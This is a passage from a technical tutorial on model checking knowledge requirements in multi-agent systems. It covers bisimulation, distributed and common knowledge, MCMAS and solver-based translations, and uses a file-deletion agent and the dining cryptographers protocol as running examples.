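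The simplified model replaces the coins with a trusted third party that collects the answers and announces only the overall result. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden proved that this replacement preserves a large class of formulas about individual knowledge, including "Alice knows that Bob knows that p". Checking the simplified model was several orders of magnitude faster. Their bisimulation only has to match a chosen set of agents and variables, so it can leave out the coins, but the result does not apply to formulas about the coins' values.

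### Why distributed knowledge is different

Suppose agents a and b each store a random bit, and the secret p is that the two bits are equal.

| World | a's bit | b's bit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 0 | true |
| v2 | 0 | 1 | false |
| v3 | 1 | 1 | true |
| v4 | 1 | 0 | false |

Agent a cannot tell v1 from v2 or v3 from v4, and agent b cannot tell v2 from v3 or v4 from v1. The links between worlds form a cycle that alternates between the agents. At every world, neither agent knows whether p is true. If p is the only basic fact in the requirement, v1 is bisimilar to v3, and v2 to v4. A minimizer will therefore produce a model with two worlds, u1 where p is true and u2 where it is false, which neither agent can tell apart.

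This is the standard counterexample for distributed knowledge. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020) presents it without the story about bits. In the four-world model, the agents can work out whether p is true by pooling their bits. In the two-world model they can't, because u2 is accessible from u1 for both of them. So D_{a,b} p, where D stands for distributed knowledge, is true at v1 but false at u1, although the two worlds are bisimilar.

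Merging worlds in this way can hide a group's knowledge of a fact but never create it, because any two worlds that no member of the group can tell apart before the merger remain indistinguishable to the group afterwards. If a group must know something, a pass on the smaller model is therefore reliable, but a failure may be a false alarm. If colluding agents must *not* know something, a failure is reliable, but the check can pass a system that leaks the secret.

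The dinner protocol shows how this could happen. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan sit in a circle in that order, and Cat has paid. Bob can see one of Cat's coins and Dan can see the other, so together they can tell from her announcement that she paid. In the simplified model, which has a trusted third party instead of coins, Bob and Dan would learn only that either Ann or Cat paid. That model is accurate about what each person knows individually, but it would satisfy a requirement that no two people can identify the payer together, which the real protocol violates.

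Common and distributed knowledge behave differently because they combine the agents' relations differently. Common knowledge depends on paths made of any members' links, and a bisimulation can match such a path step by step. Distributed knowledge depends only on links that all the members share. From u1 both agents have a link to u2, but from v1 agent a has a link to v2 and b to v4. The bisimulation matches each agent's link separately, so the matching links need not lead to the same world. Van Benthem calls an operation on relations "safe" if every bisimulation for the original relations is also one for the resulting relation. Following links in sequence and taking the union of several agents' links are both safe, but keeping only shared links typically is not.

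Rewriting the requirement does not help, because no combination of K_a and K_b can express D_{a,b} p. Van Benthem proved in the 1970s that a first-order formula about a world is equivalent to the translation of a modal formula if and only if bisimulation preserves its truth, and bisimulation does not preserve the translation of D_{a,b} p. K_a and K_b cannot express common knowledge either, although bisimulation preserves it, because it has no first-order translation.

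The simplest correct way to check distributed knowledge is to evaluate it on the original model. If that model is too large, one can use group bisimulation, which also requires the matching to respect the links that all members of each group share. This rules out matching u1 with v1, because u1 has a shared link to a world where p is false and v1 does not.

Another option is to treat the group as an additional agent, whose local state in an interpreted system is the list of its members' local states. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* shows that adding this agent separates the two models, and *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) shows that ordinary bisimulation preserves truth again if each group has its own accessibility relation. Covering every nonempty group that can be formed from n agents takes 2^n − 1 agents, which is 1,023 for n = 10, but a requirement usually mentions only one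 or two groups.

Under observational semantics, an ordinary minimizer also works if every agent's local state is counted as a basic fact. Any two states it merges then look the same to every agent, so merging them cannot change what the agents know, individually or together. The disadvantage is that it can merge fewer states, and in the example with the bits it would merge none.

A requirement should also state which version of distributed knowledge it uses, since *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) studies several versions written with the same symbol. The usual explanation, "what the group would know if its members pooled their information", is slightly inaccurate. At w2 in the three-world model, the file agent and the backup service have distributed knowledge that there is a backup *and the file agent does not know this*. If the service told the file agent about the backup, the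 second part would become false.

### Checking states one at a time

A tool can check G(delete → backup) by visiting the reachable states in any order and checking each one separately. This method does not work for G(delete → K_agent backup). At w1, K_agent backup is true if w4 is unreachable and false if w4 is reachable, even though w1 itself is the same in both cases. A tool that evaluates w1 on first reaching it might accept it, find w4 later and never return to w1. The tool must instead find all the reachable states first, then compare those in which the agent has the same local state. The next section describes algorithms for this.

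Proofs by inductive invariant need a similar change. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true in the initial state and stays true after every possible step, so it holds in every reachable state. To prove G(delete → backup), we only have to show that the condition implies delete → backup in each state separately. To prove G(delete → K_agent backup) under observational semantics, we have to check every pair of states that satisfy the condition and in which the agent has the same local state. If the agent deletes in one state, there must be a backup in the other.

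This test can fail a correct system, because the condition may also be true in unreachable states, but a system that passes satisfies the requirement. The same shortcut is unsafe for secrecy. To show that an observer does not know a secret, we need a reachable state that looks the same to the observer but lacks the secret, and an inductive invariant does not guarantee that such a state is reachable.

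A hyperproperty is a requirement that compares executions with each other. A change in an apparently unrelated part of the system can make it false. When a bug fix makes some executions impossible, G(delete → backup) stays true if it was true before. But a secrecy requirement can become false, because the fix may have removed the only execution without the secret that looked the same to the observer as one with it.

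### When an ordinary invariant check is enough

Sometimes a requirement about knowledge reduces to one about facts, by Yoram Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves this principle for conscious actions. An action is conscious for an agent if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it. If φ is true whenever an agent performs a conscious action, the agent also *knows* φ whenever it performs that action. For example, if a cash machine only ever pays out to customers with good credit, it knows when it pays out that the customer has good credit.

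The proof is short:

1. Suppose that G(act → φ) holds and that agent a acts in some reachable state s.
2. Let t be any reachable state in which a has the same local state as in s.
3. The local state determines whether a acts, so a also acts in t.
4. Therefore φ is true in t.
5. Since t could be any such state, K_a φ is true in s.

Conversely, G(act → K_a φ) implies G(act → φ) by axiom T, so the two requirements are equivalent for conscious actions. If φ is a plain fact such as "backup", an ordinary invariant check decides both.

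The principle explains the results for the three variants of the deletion example. In variants A and B, the agent deletes exactly when the report reads "ok", so its local state determines whether it deletes. The plain and knowledge requirements are therefore both true in A and both false in B. In variant C, a trigger that the agent cannot see causes deletions at w1 and w2. The agent has the same local state at w2 and w3 but deletes only at w2, so step 3 of the proof fails. The plain requirement is true in C, but the knowledge requirement is false.

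To use the principle, an engineer has to check that the code that decides on the action reads only the agent's local state *as the model defines it*. This condition can fail if the model leaves out some of the agent's memory. That is why the previous section's agent, which deletes only within two steps of a report's arrival, violates the knowledge requirement under observational semantics. If the local state contains only the current display, the agent may delete in one state but not in another with the same local state. Adding the report's arrival time and the current time to the local state makes the plain and knowledge requirements equivalent again.

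*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) meets the condition by assuming deterministic protocols, under which an agent always does the same thing in the same local state. Some random choices are also acceptable. For example, the file agent in the previous section's interpreted system may either wait or delete when the report reads "ok". If the model allows both choices in every reachable state where the report reads "ok", then in step 3 the agent *could* also delete in t. G(act → φ) covers that possibility too, so φ must be true in t. The equivalence fails only if the choice depends on something outside the agent's local state, as in variant C.

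For conscious actions, then, adding K_agent to a requirement does not make it stricter. For other actions, it can add less than expected, depending on what the local state records. If the agent in variant C could observe its own deletions, it would know at w2 that there is a backup, as would an overseer who sees when deletions happen. An engineer who wants the agent to know *before* it acts should require the knowledge at the moment before the deletion.

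The argument extends to common knowledge if agents act simultaneously. Suppose the file agent and the backup service approve a deletion at the same moment or not at all, each decides using only its local state, and they approve only when a backup exists. In any state where they approve, each agent also approves in every state it considers possible. The other agent must approve there too, so a backup exists in those states. Repeating this step covers all the states that matter for common knowledge, so the two agents have common knowledge of the backup whenever they approve.

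Belief is a weaker requirement than knowledge. If G(act → φ) holds for a conscious action, the agent knows φ when it acts and therefore believes it. But the belief requirement can also hold when G(act → φ) fails, as in variant B, so a failed invariant check does not show that the belief requirement fails.

The table lists the safe methods for each operator, assuming that φ is a plain fact and the requirement specifies the accessibility relations. The last column covers requirements of the form G(act → …).

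| Operator | First-order translation | Merging worlds | Checking each state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| □φ, over all reachable states | yes | safe | yes, by checking φ in every state |
| K_a φ | yes | safe if the matching respects a's relation | only if a's local state determines the action |
| B_a φ | yes, using the most plausible worlds | safe if the matching respects that relation | a pass is reliable if a's local state determines the action; a failure is not |
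| Common knowledge of φ | no, except on a given finite model | safe if the matching respects every member's relation | only if the members act together, each using its own local state |
| Distributed knowledge of φ | yes | unsafe with ordinary bisimulation; use group bisimulation or treat the group as an agent | only if the members' combined local states determine the action |
| O_a φ | yes, using the acceptable worlds | safe if the matching respects that relation | no, because the acceptable worlds may be unreachable |

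## Running a model checker on a finite model

Because K compares states, a model checker has to find every reachable state before it can evaluate a knowledge formula. It starts with the initial state, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new states. In the deletion example, it finds w3, w2 and w1 in that order, and then w4 if the service can lose backups.

### The labelling algorithm

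The checker then works through the formula from the inside out and computes the set of states where each part is true. For a basic fact, it looks this up in the model. For ¬φ it takes all the reachable states outside the set for φ, and for φ ∨ ψ it combines the two sets. For K_a φ, Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, use three steps:

1. Take the reachable states where φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state that a cannot tell apart from one of them.
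3. Return the reachable states that are left.

The procedure starts from the failures because if φ fails at one state, a doesn't know φ at any state that looks the same to a. For K_agent backup in the three-world model, step 1 gives w3, step 2 adds w2, and step 3 returns w1. If w4 is reachable, step 1 gives w3 and w4, step 2 adds w2 and w1, and step 3 returns no states. Both results match the table in the first section.

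For groups, only step 2 changes:

- **Everybody knows φ:** add every state that at least one member cannot tell apart from a failing state.
- **Distributed knowledge of φ:** add a state only if there is one failing state that no member can tell apart from it.
- **Common knowledge of φ:** do the same as for "everybody knows", but treat the added states as failing too, and repeat until there is nothing to add.

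The table shows these rules applied to "backup" in the three-world model. The group consists of the file agent, which sees only the report, and the backup service, which sees only whether a backup exists.

| Operator | Fails "backup" | Added in step 2 | Where the formula is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_agent | w3 | w2 | w1 |
| Everybody knows | w3 | w2 | w1 |
| Distributed knowledge | w3 | none | w1, w2 |
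| Common knowledge | w3 | w2, then w1 | nowhere |

The loop for common knowledge stops at a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. It always reaches one because every earlier round adds at least one state and the model has finitely many.

The rule for distributed knowledge requires *one* failing state that all the members confuse with the present one. In the previous section's example of two random bits, agent a confuses v1 with v2, agent b confuses v1 with v4, and the secret p is false at both v2 and v4. A program that computed each agent's additions separately and kept only the states common to both would add v1, and would wrongly conclude that the agents could not work out p by pooling their bits.

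The checker evaluates nested operators with the same rules, from the inside out. For K_service K_agent backup, it first finds that K_agent backup is true only at w1. The full formula therefore fails at w2 and w3. It also fails at w1, because the service cannot distinguish w1 from w2, so no state satisfies it. The system satisfies a requirement if the complete formula is true at every initial state.

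MCMAS, which Lomuscio and colleagues built, runs this algorithm on models in the interpreted-system format. Two modelling mistakes can make its results wrong. The first is letting a number exceed its declared range. MCMAS then replaces the number with a value inside the range, so a counter for the age of a report could make an old report look newer. The second is leaving a state without a successor, because the algorithms assume that every state has one. MCMAS tests for these mistakes only if the user requests these checks.

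### Storing sets as decision diagrams

Labelling takes little work per state, but each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. MCMAS therefore stores a set as a condition that exactly its members satisfy, instead of listing them. It represents the condition as an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits any question whose answer makes no difference.

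The worlds w1, w2 and w3 satisfy ok → backup. Their diagram first tests whether the report reads "ok". If it doesn't, the world is in the set. If it does, the diagram tests whether there is a backup. If the model also contained 20 unrelated facts that could take any combination of values, the set would grow to 3 × 2^20 states, more than three million, but the diagram would still have only two tests.

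For a fixed order of questions, every set has exactly one diagram. The checker can therefore detect when the common-knowledge loop has finished by comparing two diagrams. It can also combine sets and take complements without listing their members. For step 2 of K_a, MCMAS takes the condition for the failing states, removes the variables that agent a cannot observe, and keeps only the reachable states that satisfy the result. In the three-world model, the failing condition is ¬ok ∧ ¬backup. Removing "backup", which the file agent can't observe, leaves ¬ok, and the reachable states that satisfy it are w2 and w3.

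The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Take the condition "some file is being deleted and has no backup" for n files. If all the questions about deletions come before any about backups, the diagram has to keep track of every combination of deleted files. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this shape, whose diagram needs 2^(n+1) nodes in this order, or about 2.1 million for 20 files. Putting each file's deletion and backup questions together reduces that to 42 nodes, made up of 40 questions and two end points.

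Finding a good variable order is difficult, so MCMAS reorders the variables as it runs and lets the user choose among four initial groupings. In one of Lomuscio and colleagues' tests, a puzzle about racing horses, the third grouping took 525 seconds for 35 horses, while each of the others took more than 2,000. For 40 horses, the third grouping exceeded the 24-hour time limit, while the first finished in 224 seconds. A timeout may therefore be due only to a bad variable order.

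### The dining cryptographers by hand

Chaum's protocol for anonymous announcements, described in the previous section, is a standard test for these tools. With three diners, Ann, Bob and Cat, it is small enough to check by hand. Either one of the diners paid for the meal or their employer did. Each diner announces whether their two coins landed the same way, except that a diner who paid announces the opposite.

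There are four possibilities for who paid (Ann, Bob, Cat or none of them) and eight for the coins, which makes 32 worlds. The payer and the coins determine the announcements, so the announcements add no further worlds.

Suppose Ann did not pay and both of her coins landed heads. She doesn't know who paid or how the coin between Bob and Cat landed, so six worlds are possible for her before she hears the others:

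| Who paid | Coin between Bob and Cat | Bob announces | Cat announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | heads | same | same |
| none of them | tails | different | different |
| Bob | heads | different | same |
| Bob | tails | same | different |
| Cat | heads | same | different |
| Cat | tails | different | same |

If none of the diners paid, only one world remains possible for Ann after the announcements, so she knows that nobody paid. If Bob or Cat paid, two worlds remain possible, one for each payer, so she learns that one of them paid but not which. The same holds for the other results of Ann's coins.

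The privacy requirement for Ann is:

G((announced ∧ ¬paid_Ann) → (K_Ann nobody ∨ (K_Ann(paid_Bob ∨ paid_Cat) ∧ ¬K_Ann paid_Bob ∧ ¬K_Ann paid_Cat)))

Here "announced" means that all three have spoken, and "nobody" means that no diner paid. The formula also requires the protocol to be useful. If it contained only the two parts with ¬K_Ann, a protocol with uninformative announcements would satisfy it.

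The labelling algorithm gives the same answer as the table. For K_Ann paid_Bob, it starts with the 24 worlds where paid_Bob is false. Each of the eight worlds where Bob paid looks the same to Ann as one where Cat paid, so step 2 adds all eight, and the formula is true in no world. For K_Ann(paid_Bob ∨ paid_Cat), it starts with 16 worlds and step 2 adds none, so the formula is true in the other 16. The algorithm also shows that the diners gain common knowledge of whether one of them paid. In a world where none of them paid, each diner considers only that world possible, so no chain of links leads from it to a world where one of them did.

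These counts depend on what the model lets Ann observe. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (van der Meyden, 2016) uses a model in which each diner sees the individual coins and announcements, as in the table. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes a coarser model, in which a diner's local state records only whether their two coins match, whether they paid, and whether the number of "different" announcements is odd. Ann would then consider four worlds possible if nobody at the table paid and eight if Bob or Cat did. The requirement holds in both models, but the coarser one tests privacy only against a diner who ignores who announced what.

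### How fast the tools were

Lomuscio and colleagues used this requirement to compare MCMAS with two other model checkers. MCK was the first tool based on decision diagrams that could check formulas about knowledge and time, and MCTK is an extension of NuSMV, a widely used checker for temporal formulas. The researchers adapted the models to have the same number of variables, used observational semantics, and ran all three tools on the same computer with a limit of 24 hours. The times are in seconds:

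| Diners | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.401 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 74.655 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 47,937 | 34.790 |
| 30 | 1.476 | timeout | 2.946 |
| 50 | 13.437 | timeout | 72.444 |
| 60 | 14.180 | timeout | timeout |

With 60 diners, there are 61 × 2^60 combinations of payer and coins, about 7 × 10^19. That is too many for any computer to list, but MCMAS took only 14 seconds. The knowledge operators seem to have added little to the running time. With 50 diners, MCMAS took 12.98 seconds to check a purely temporal formula, almost as long as it took to check the privacy requirement, which suggests that it spent most of its time finding the reachable states.

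The ranking is less reliable than the overall scale. MCMAS's own developers ran the test, and it covers a single protocol. MCTK took twelve times as long for 20 diners as for 30, so the time for one size is a poor predictor of the time for the next.

The figures also predate an improvement to MCK. Van der Meyden added a step that removes variables before the check if they cannot affect the formula, given what the agents observe. For three diners, this reduced 48 variables to nine. The time for 12 diners fell from 2,775 seconds to 0.05, and 100 diners took 9.69 seconds. These times are not comparable with those in the table because they come from a different computer and assume perfect recall, which usually makes checking take more computation. Each is the best of three runs, and van der Meyden chose the examples partly because the method suited them. In a protocol for transferring one of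 two secret messages, the new step doubled the time for one formula on the three largest models. All these measurements are about a decade old, so they are a poor basis for choosing a tool today.

### Announcements as updates of the model

In MCMAS, an announcement is a step in time that changes the agents' local states, whereas in dynamic epistemic logic it is an operation on the model. A truthful public announcement of ψ deletes every world where ψ is false, and [!ψ]φ means that if ψ is true, then φ is true after everyone hears ψ. Other updates represent private messages, which only some agents hear, or events that change the facts.

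In the dinner example, the model starts with 32 worlds. Ann's announcement of "same" leaves 16, Bob's "different" leaves eight, and Cat's "same" leaves six, two for each possible payer. If Ann did not pay and has two heads, the number of worlds possible for her falls from six to three after Bob's announcement and to two after Cat's. Her local state does not need to record the announcements, because the worlds they ruled out are no longer in the model.

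This approach suits protocols and puzzles with a short, known sequence of messages. A formula in this language covers only the updates it names, so it can't replace a requirement that begins with G and applies to an infinite execution.

In November 2025, Behnke and colleagues compared three ways of representing the models for such checks:

- **Kripke models** list every world and every link.
- **Symbolic structures** store a condition for the possible worlds as a decision diagram, together with the variables each agent observes.
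- **Succinct models** describe each agent's links by a small "mental program", which turns the present world into the worlds that the agent considers possible.

For the file agent, which sees only the report, a symbolic structure would record the list {ok}. The mental program would be "set *backup* to true or false". A list of observed variables always produces an equivalence relation, so it can represent knowledge but not belief. For belief, a symbolic structure uses a formula that relates the variables of one world to those of another.

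Behnke and colleagues' results concern worst-case complexity and size, not running time. For knowledge with or without public announcements, checking takes polynomial time on a Kripke model but is PSPACE-complete on a symbolic structure. Complexity is measured against the size of the input, and a symbolic structure can be exponentially smaller than the Kripke model it represents, so the higher complexity does not make symbolic structures worse. With more general updates, the problem is PSPACE-complete for both. They conclude that engineers should write the system description directly in a compact form rather than build a Kripke model and convert it.

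They also describe a trade-off between time and memory. Their model checker SMCDEL updates a decision diagram after each announcement. This works well in practice, but a short announcement can require an exponentially large diagram. Their new algorithm instead keeps a list of the announcements and examines the possible worlds one at a time, which needs little memory but may take exponential time. Converting a mental program into a decision diagram can also increase its size exponentially, and they conjecture that the reverse conversion can too. They leave benchmarks of all the methods to future work.

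### Short executions and unlimited numbers of agents

If a model is too large to explore fully, bounded model checking can search the part within k steps of the initial state. Lomuscio and Penczek explain that it encodes the executions up to that length, together with the violation being checked for, as one propositional formula. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the checker increases k and tries again.

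A search that finds no violation proves the requirement only if k is large enough to cover every reachable state. In the deletion example with lost backups, the agent deletes at w1, which takes two steps to reach. The state that makes this a violation is w4, which takes three: the service copies the file, reports and loses the backup. The search therefore misses the violation with k = 2 and finds it with k = 3.

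The method also can't find every kind of violation. It works for claims that a few executions can establish. For example, one reachable state that looks the same to the agent and has no backup is enough to show that the agent does not know there is a backup. But a secrecy requirement is violated only if an observer knows the secret, which depends on all the reachable states that look the same to the observer, including those more than k steps away. A bounded search can therefore refute a requirement that an agent must know something, but not a requirement that an observer must never know it. Lomuscio and Penczek describe an unbounded version that handles both, but it has to consider the whole model again.

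Even a complete check covers only one size of system, so the MCMAS result for 60 diners proves nothing about 61. Parameterised checking is used to seek a proof for any number of agents, and experimental versions of MCMAS include it. One technique is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that if the requirement holds for all systems up to that size, it holds for all larger ones too. The agents have to be copies of a few templates, and the cutoff has to be justified for the kind of system being checked. If no cutoff can be found, the requirement may still be true for every size.

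For the dining cryptographers, a short argument covers any number of diners. Suppose that Bob paid, and that Ann and Cat are two other people at the table. Two routes around the table lead from Bob to Cat, and one of them does not pass Ann. Turn over every coin on that route and make Cat the payer instead of Bob:

- Diners between Bob and Cat on the route see both of their coins change, so their announcements stay the same.
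- Bob and Cat each see one coin change, which would reverse their announcements, but each has also changed between paying and not paying, which reverses them back.
- Ann sees neither of her coins change.

Ann observes the same things in both worlds, so she can't know that Bob paid. With three diners, the route has a single coin, so the table pairs each world where Bob paid with one where Cat paid and that coin landed the other way. The argument does not apply to colluders, who together may see coins on both routes.

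### Reading a counterexample

When G(delete → backup) fails, the model checker can print an execution that leads to a deletion without a backup. When G(delete → K_agent backup) fails, the execution may end with the agent deleting a file that does have a backup, as at w1. The counterexample then pairs w1 with w4, a state that looks the same to the agent but has no backup. MCMAS finds w4 by taking all the states that the agent cannot tell apart from w1 and picking one where "backup" is false.

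An engineer should first compare everything the real agent would observe in the two states. If its reports carry a time stamp that the model leaves out, the agent might be able to tell a stale report from a fresh one, so the time stamp belongs in its local state. The engineer should then check whether the second state can occur in the real system. Removing the action "lose" from the model would make w4 unreachable and the requirement would pass, but this is only justified if the real service cannot lose a backup. Otherwise the software has to change. For example, the agent could ask for fresh confirmation and the service could keep the backup until the deletion is finished.

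In a counterexample to distributed knowledge, the second state must look the same as the first to every member of the group. A counterexample to common knowledge is a chain of states, such as the one from w1 through w2 to w3 in the three-world model.

A failed secrecy requirement has no such pair, because the problem is a missing state. Suppose the coin between Bob and Cat always lands heads. If Ann also has two heads and hears "different" from Bob and "same" from Cat, the table leaves only one world, and she knows that Bob paid. The model checker prints an execution in which the diners follow the protocol correctly. To find the fault, the engineer has to work out which execution should have looked the same to Ann and why the model does not contain it. Here, the missing execution is the one where Cat paid and the coin landed tails.

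## Translating the requirement for solvers and theorem provers

A model checker such as MCMAS needs a finite model, but many requirements concern systems that don't have one. A file agent may compare dates, and there is no latest date. A rule about "every file" needs a quantifier, and the number of files may have no limit. Few model checkers support rules that combine obligation, knowledge and time, such as "before it deletes a file, the agent ought to know that there is a backup". In these cases, an engineer can translate the requirement into another logic that has good tools. SMT solvers suit programs with unbounded data, logics of hyperproperties suit requirements that compare executions, and theorem provers suit unusual combinations of operators.

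### From a program to a first-order formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a first-order formula true, and the formula may contain arithmetic. To use one for a requirement such as "after program P, agent a knows that x = y + 5", we have to translate the requirement into a first-order formula without the program or the knowledge operator.

In 2023, Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues, in *Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-centred Programs*, published rules for doing this. Their logic lists the agents that can see each variable, and in it [P]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program P. Suppose that the backup service stores the day of the latest backup in y, which the file agent can't see. The service runs the program x := y + 5, which shows the agent the day x on which the backup expires. The requirement [x := y + 5] K_agent(x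 = y + 5) becomes a first-order formula in three steps:

1. The assignment introduces a variable k for the new value of x, visible to the same agents as x. The requirement becomes ∀k [!(k = y + 5)] K_agent(k = y + 5), where [!ψ] is the public announcement operator from the previous section.
2. The announcement becomes the first part of an "if … then" formula. It also limits the states that the agent still considers possible.
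3. K_agent becomes a quantifier over the variables that the agent can't see, here only y. We write y′ for the values that the agent considers possible.

The result is:

∀k(k = y + 5 → ∀y′(k = y′ + 5 → k = y′ + 5))

This is true for every y, because the innermost "if … then" has the same formula on both sides. The agent would know the equation even if it could see neither variable, because the logic assumes that every agent knows the program.

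Requirements about the data are less trivial. If the file last changed on day 7, the agent should know that the backup is from day 7 or later. The same steps turn [x := y + 5] K_agent(y ≥ 7) into ∀k(k = y + 5 → ∀y′(k = y′ + 5 → y′ ≥ 7)). Since the agent can work out y from the expiry date, this formula is true exactly when y ≥ 7. A solver searching for a violation could return y = 3.

A test, written ψ?, lets the program continue only if ψ is true, and every agent learns that ψ was true. Suppose the service runs only the test (y ≥ 7)? and shows no expiry date. Then [(y ≥ 7)?] K_agent(y ≥ 7) becomes y ≥ 7 → ∀y′(y′ ≥ 7 → y′ ≥ 7), which is always true. Without the test, K_agent(y ≥ 7) would become ∀y′(y′ ≥ 7), which is false.

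Because tests are public, they can give agents in the model information that the real agents lack. The language builds "if ψ then P else Q" from a test for each branch, so every agent learns whether ψ was true. In variant C of the deletion example, a trigger that the agent could not see caused the deletions. If an engineer modelled this as "if trigger then delete", the agent would learn whether the trigger was true, and the knowledge requirement would pass when it should fail. An assignment to a hidden variable, such as deleted := trigger, avoids the problem.

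The order of the program and the knowledge operator also matters. *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes [P] K_a φ, where a knows φ after the run, from K_a [P] φ, where a knows beforehand that φ will hold after the run. In the paper's example, x and y are either true or false, and a sees x but not y. The formula [x := y] K_a x is true in the two states where y is true, because a sees the result. K_a [x := y] x is true in no state, because a can't see y. An agent deciding whether to run a clean-up script needs to know beforehand what will hold after the run, and a translation from 2017 could not express this kind of knowledge.

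### How the solvers performed

Both groups tested their translations on the dining cryptographers problem, and let each diner see the combined result of the announcements but not who announced what. Belardinelli and colleagues needed 0.07 seconds to check a privacy requirement for five diners and 70 seconds for ten, while MCMAS needed 0.17 and 0.18 seconds. At one point they write that their method is ten times as fast as MCMAS for five diners, but by their reported times it is only 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast. Their software replaced each quantifier with a list of all possible values, which lost much of the advantage of using a solver. They describe the tool as a proof of concept.

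Rajaona and colleagues kept the quantifiers and used the solver Z3. They checked the privacy requirement for 50 diners in 31 seconds, but the check for 100 diners exceeded their ten-minute limit. Three simpler requirements took at most 1.27 seconds each for 200 diners. On the privacy requirement, their method was also faster than their own reimplementation of the 2017 translation. However, that reimplementation took 4.86 seconds for ten diners, whereas Belardinelli and colleagues cite 0.1 seconds for the original, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

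Their other test was a puzzle with nested knowledge. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday, then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day:

- May 15, 16 or 19
- June 17 or 18
- July 14 or 16
- August 14, 15 or 17

Albert says he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. This rules out May and June, which contain the only 19th and the only 18th in the list. Bernard says he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th. Albert then says he knows too, so the month can't be August, and the birthday is July 16. Each statement is an announcement about knowledge, so the rules above translate the conversation into one first-order formula. The translation took 0.10 seconds, and the solver CVC5 found the answer in another 0.60 seconds.

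To check a requirement, the tools have the solver search for a starting state in which the translated formula is false. If there is none, the requirement holds for every starting state the engineer allowed. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time, we learn nothing about the requirement. No solver can avoid this in general, because formulas that combine quantifiers over the integers with addition and multiplication are undecidable. Neither language has loops, so the method does not cover an agent that runs indefinitely.

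### Using IC3 for knowledge

IC3 is a method for proving state invariants that can handle such systems. It keeps a series of conditions, each covering all states reachable within a certain number of steps and perhaps some others. When a condition includes a bad state, IC3 checks whether a state allowed by the previous condition leads to it. If not, it strengthens the condition to exclude the bad state and as many similar states as possible. It succeeds when two neighbouring conditions become identical, because that condition is then an inductive invariant. With an SMT solver, IC3 also works for many systems with infinitely many states.

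As an earlier section explained, a knowledge requirement isn't a state invariant, so IC3 can't check it directly. *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta, 2016) shows how to check some of these requirements with IC3 unmodified. The method covers KL1, the formulas about time and knowledge in which no K appears inside another, under observational semantics. It replaces each K with a placeholder that can be true or false in any state, and works out the placeholder's correct value only when a counterexample depends on it.

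For G(delete → K_agent backup), the algorithm first checks G(delete → p), where p is the placeholder:

1. IC3 finds a violation at w1, where the agent deletes, with p set to false.
2. The agent sees an "ok" report at w1, so the algorithm asks IC3 to check G(ok → backup). This is an ordinary invariant.
3. In the three-world model the invariant holds, so the agent does know that there is a backup and p should have been true. The algorithm adds the lemma ok → p.
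4. IC3 checks G(delete → p) again with this lemma. The agent deletes only on an "ok" report, so there is no violation and the requirement holds.

If w4 is reachable, the check in step 2 fails, so false was the correct value for the placeholder and the violation at w1 is real.

When there are infinitely many possible observations, a lemma about one of them may not be enough. In one of Cimatti and colleagues' examples, several people each vote for a whole number, and a jury sees only the total. The jury must never know the first person's vote. This requirement fails if everyone votes 0, because a total of 0 reveals every vote. To show that this is the only exception, the algorithm generalizes its lemmas so that one lemma covers infinitely many totals.

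The algorithm always finishes on finite systems. On infinite systems with only finitely many possible observations, it finishes if every call to IC3 finishes and the requirement has no temporal operators outside K except an initial G. It is not guaranteed to finish on other infinite systems. The diagnosis formula G(fault → F K_a P fault) belongs to KL1 but has F outside K, so the algorithm has to examine whole executions instead of single states.

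In the experiments, the algorithm solved all 118 finite problems within an hour each, while MCMAS timed out on 20 and MCK on 66. For 240 dining cryptographers, it took 175 seconds and MCMAS took 1,583. However, the requirements were simpler than the privacy requirement. One was that a diner who paid knows that nobody else did. The researchers also tested an infinite model of batteries and sensors in an aircraft or spacecraft. To represent an observer with limited memory, they added a queue of its latest observations to the state. The algorithm handled a memory of 40 steps in about 16 minutes, with 20 real-valued variables and more than 500 true-or-false ones. When they instead computed in advance the states in which the agent knows the fact in question, as MCMAS does, a memory of only five steps took more than an hour.

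### Comparing executions side by side

Another approach is to treat the requirement as a hyperproperty. Under perfect recall, a checker can test G(delete → K_agent backup) by running two copies of the system side by side, as in the check for diagnosis. A violation is a pair of executions that have looked the same to the agent so far, where the agent deletes in one and no backup exists in the other. Secrecy requires every execution with the secret to have a matching one without it, so searching for one bad pair is not enough.

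Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, translate such formulas into FO[<,E], a first-order logic in which each variable stands for a moment in a particular execution. The formula x < y means that x comes before y in the same execution. E(x, y) means that x and y are equally many steps from the start, possibly in different executions. K_a φ at x becomes:

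∀y((E(x, y) ∧ same_a(x, y)) → φ(y))

Here same_a(x, y) abbreviates a formula that is true when a's observations in the two executions agree at every step up to x and y. This is the standard translation, with the accessibility relation written out in terms of observations. A formula in FO[<,E] can introduce a new execution at any moment. The better-known logic HyperLTL only allows quantifiers over executions at the start of a formula, so it can't express every requirement about knowledge over time.

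### Requirements that a system be explainable

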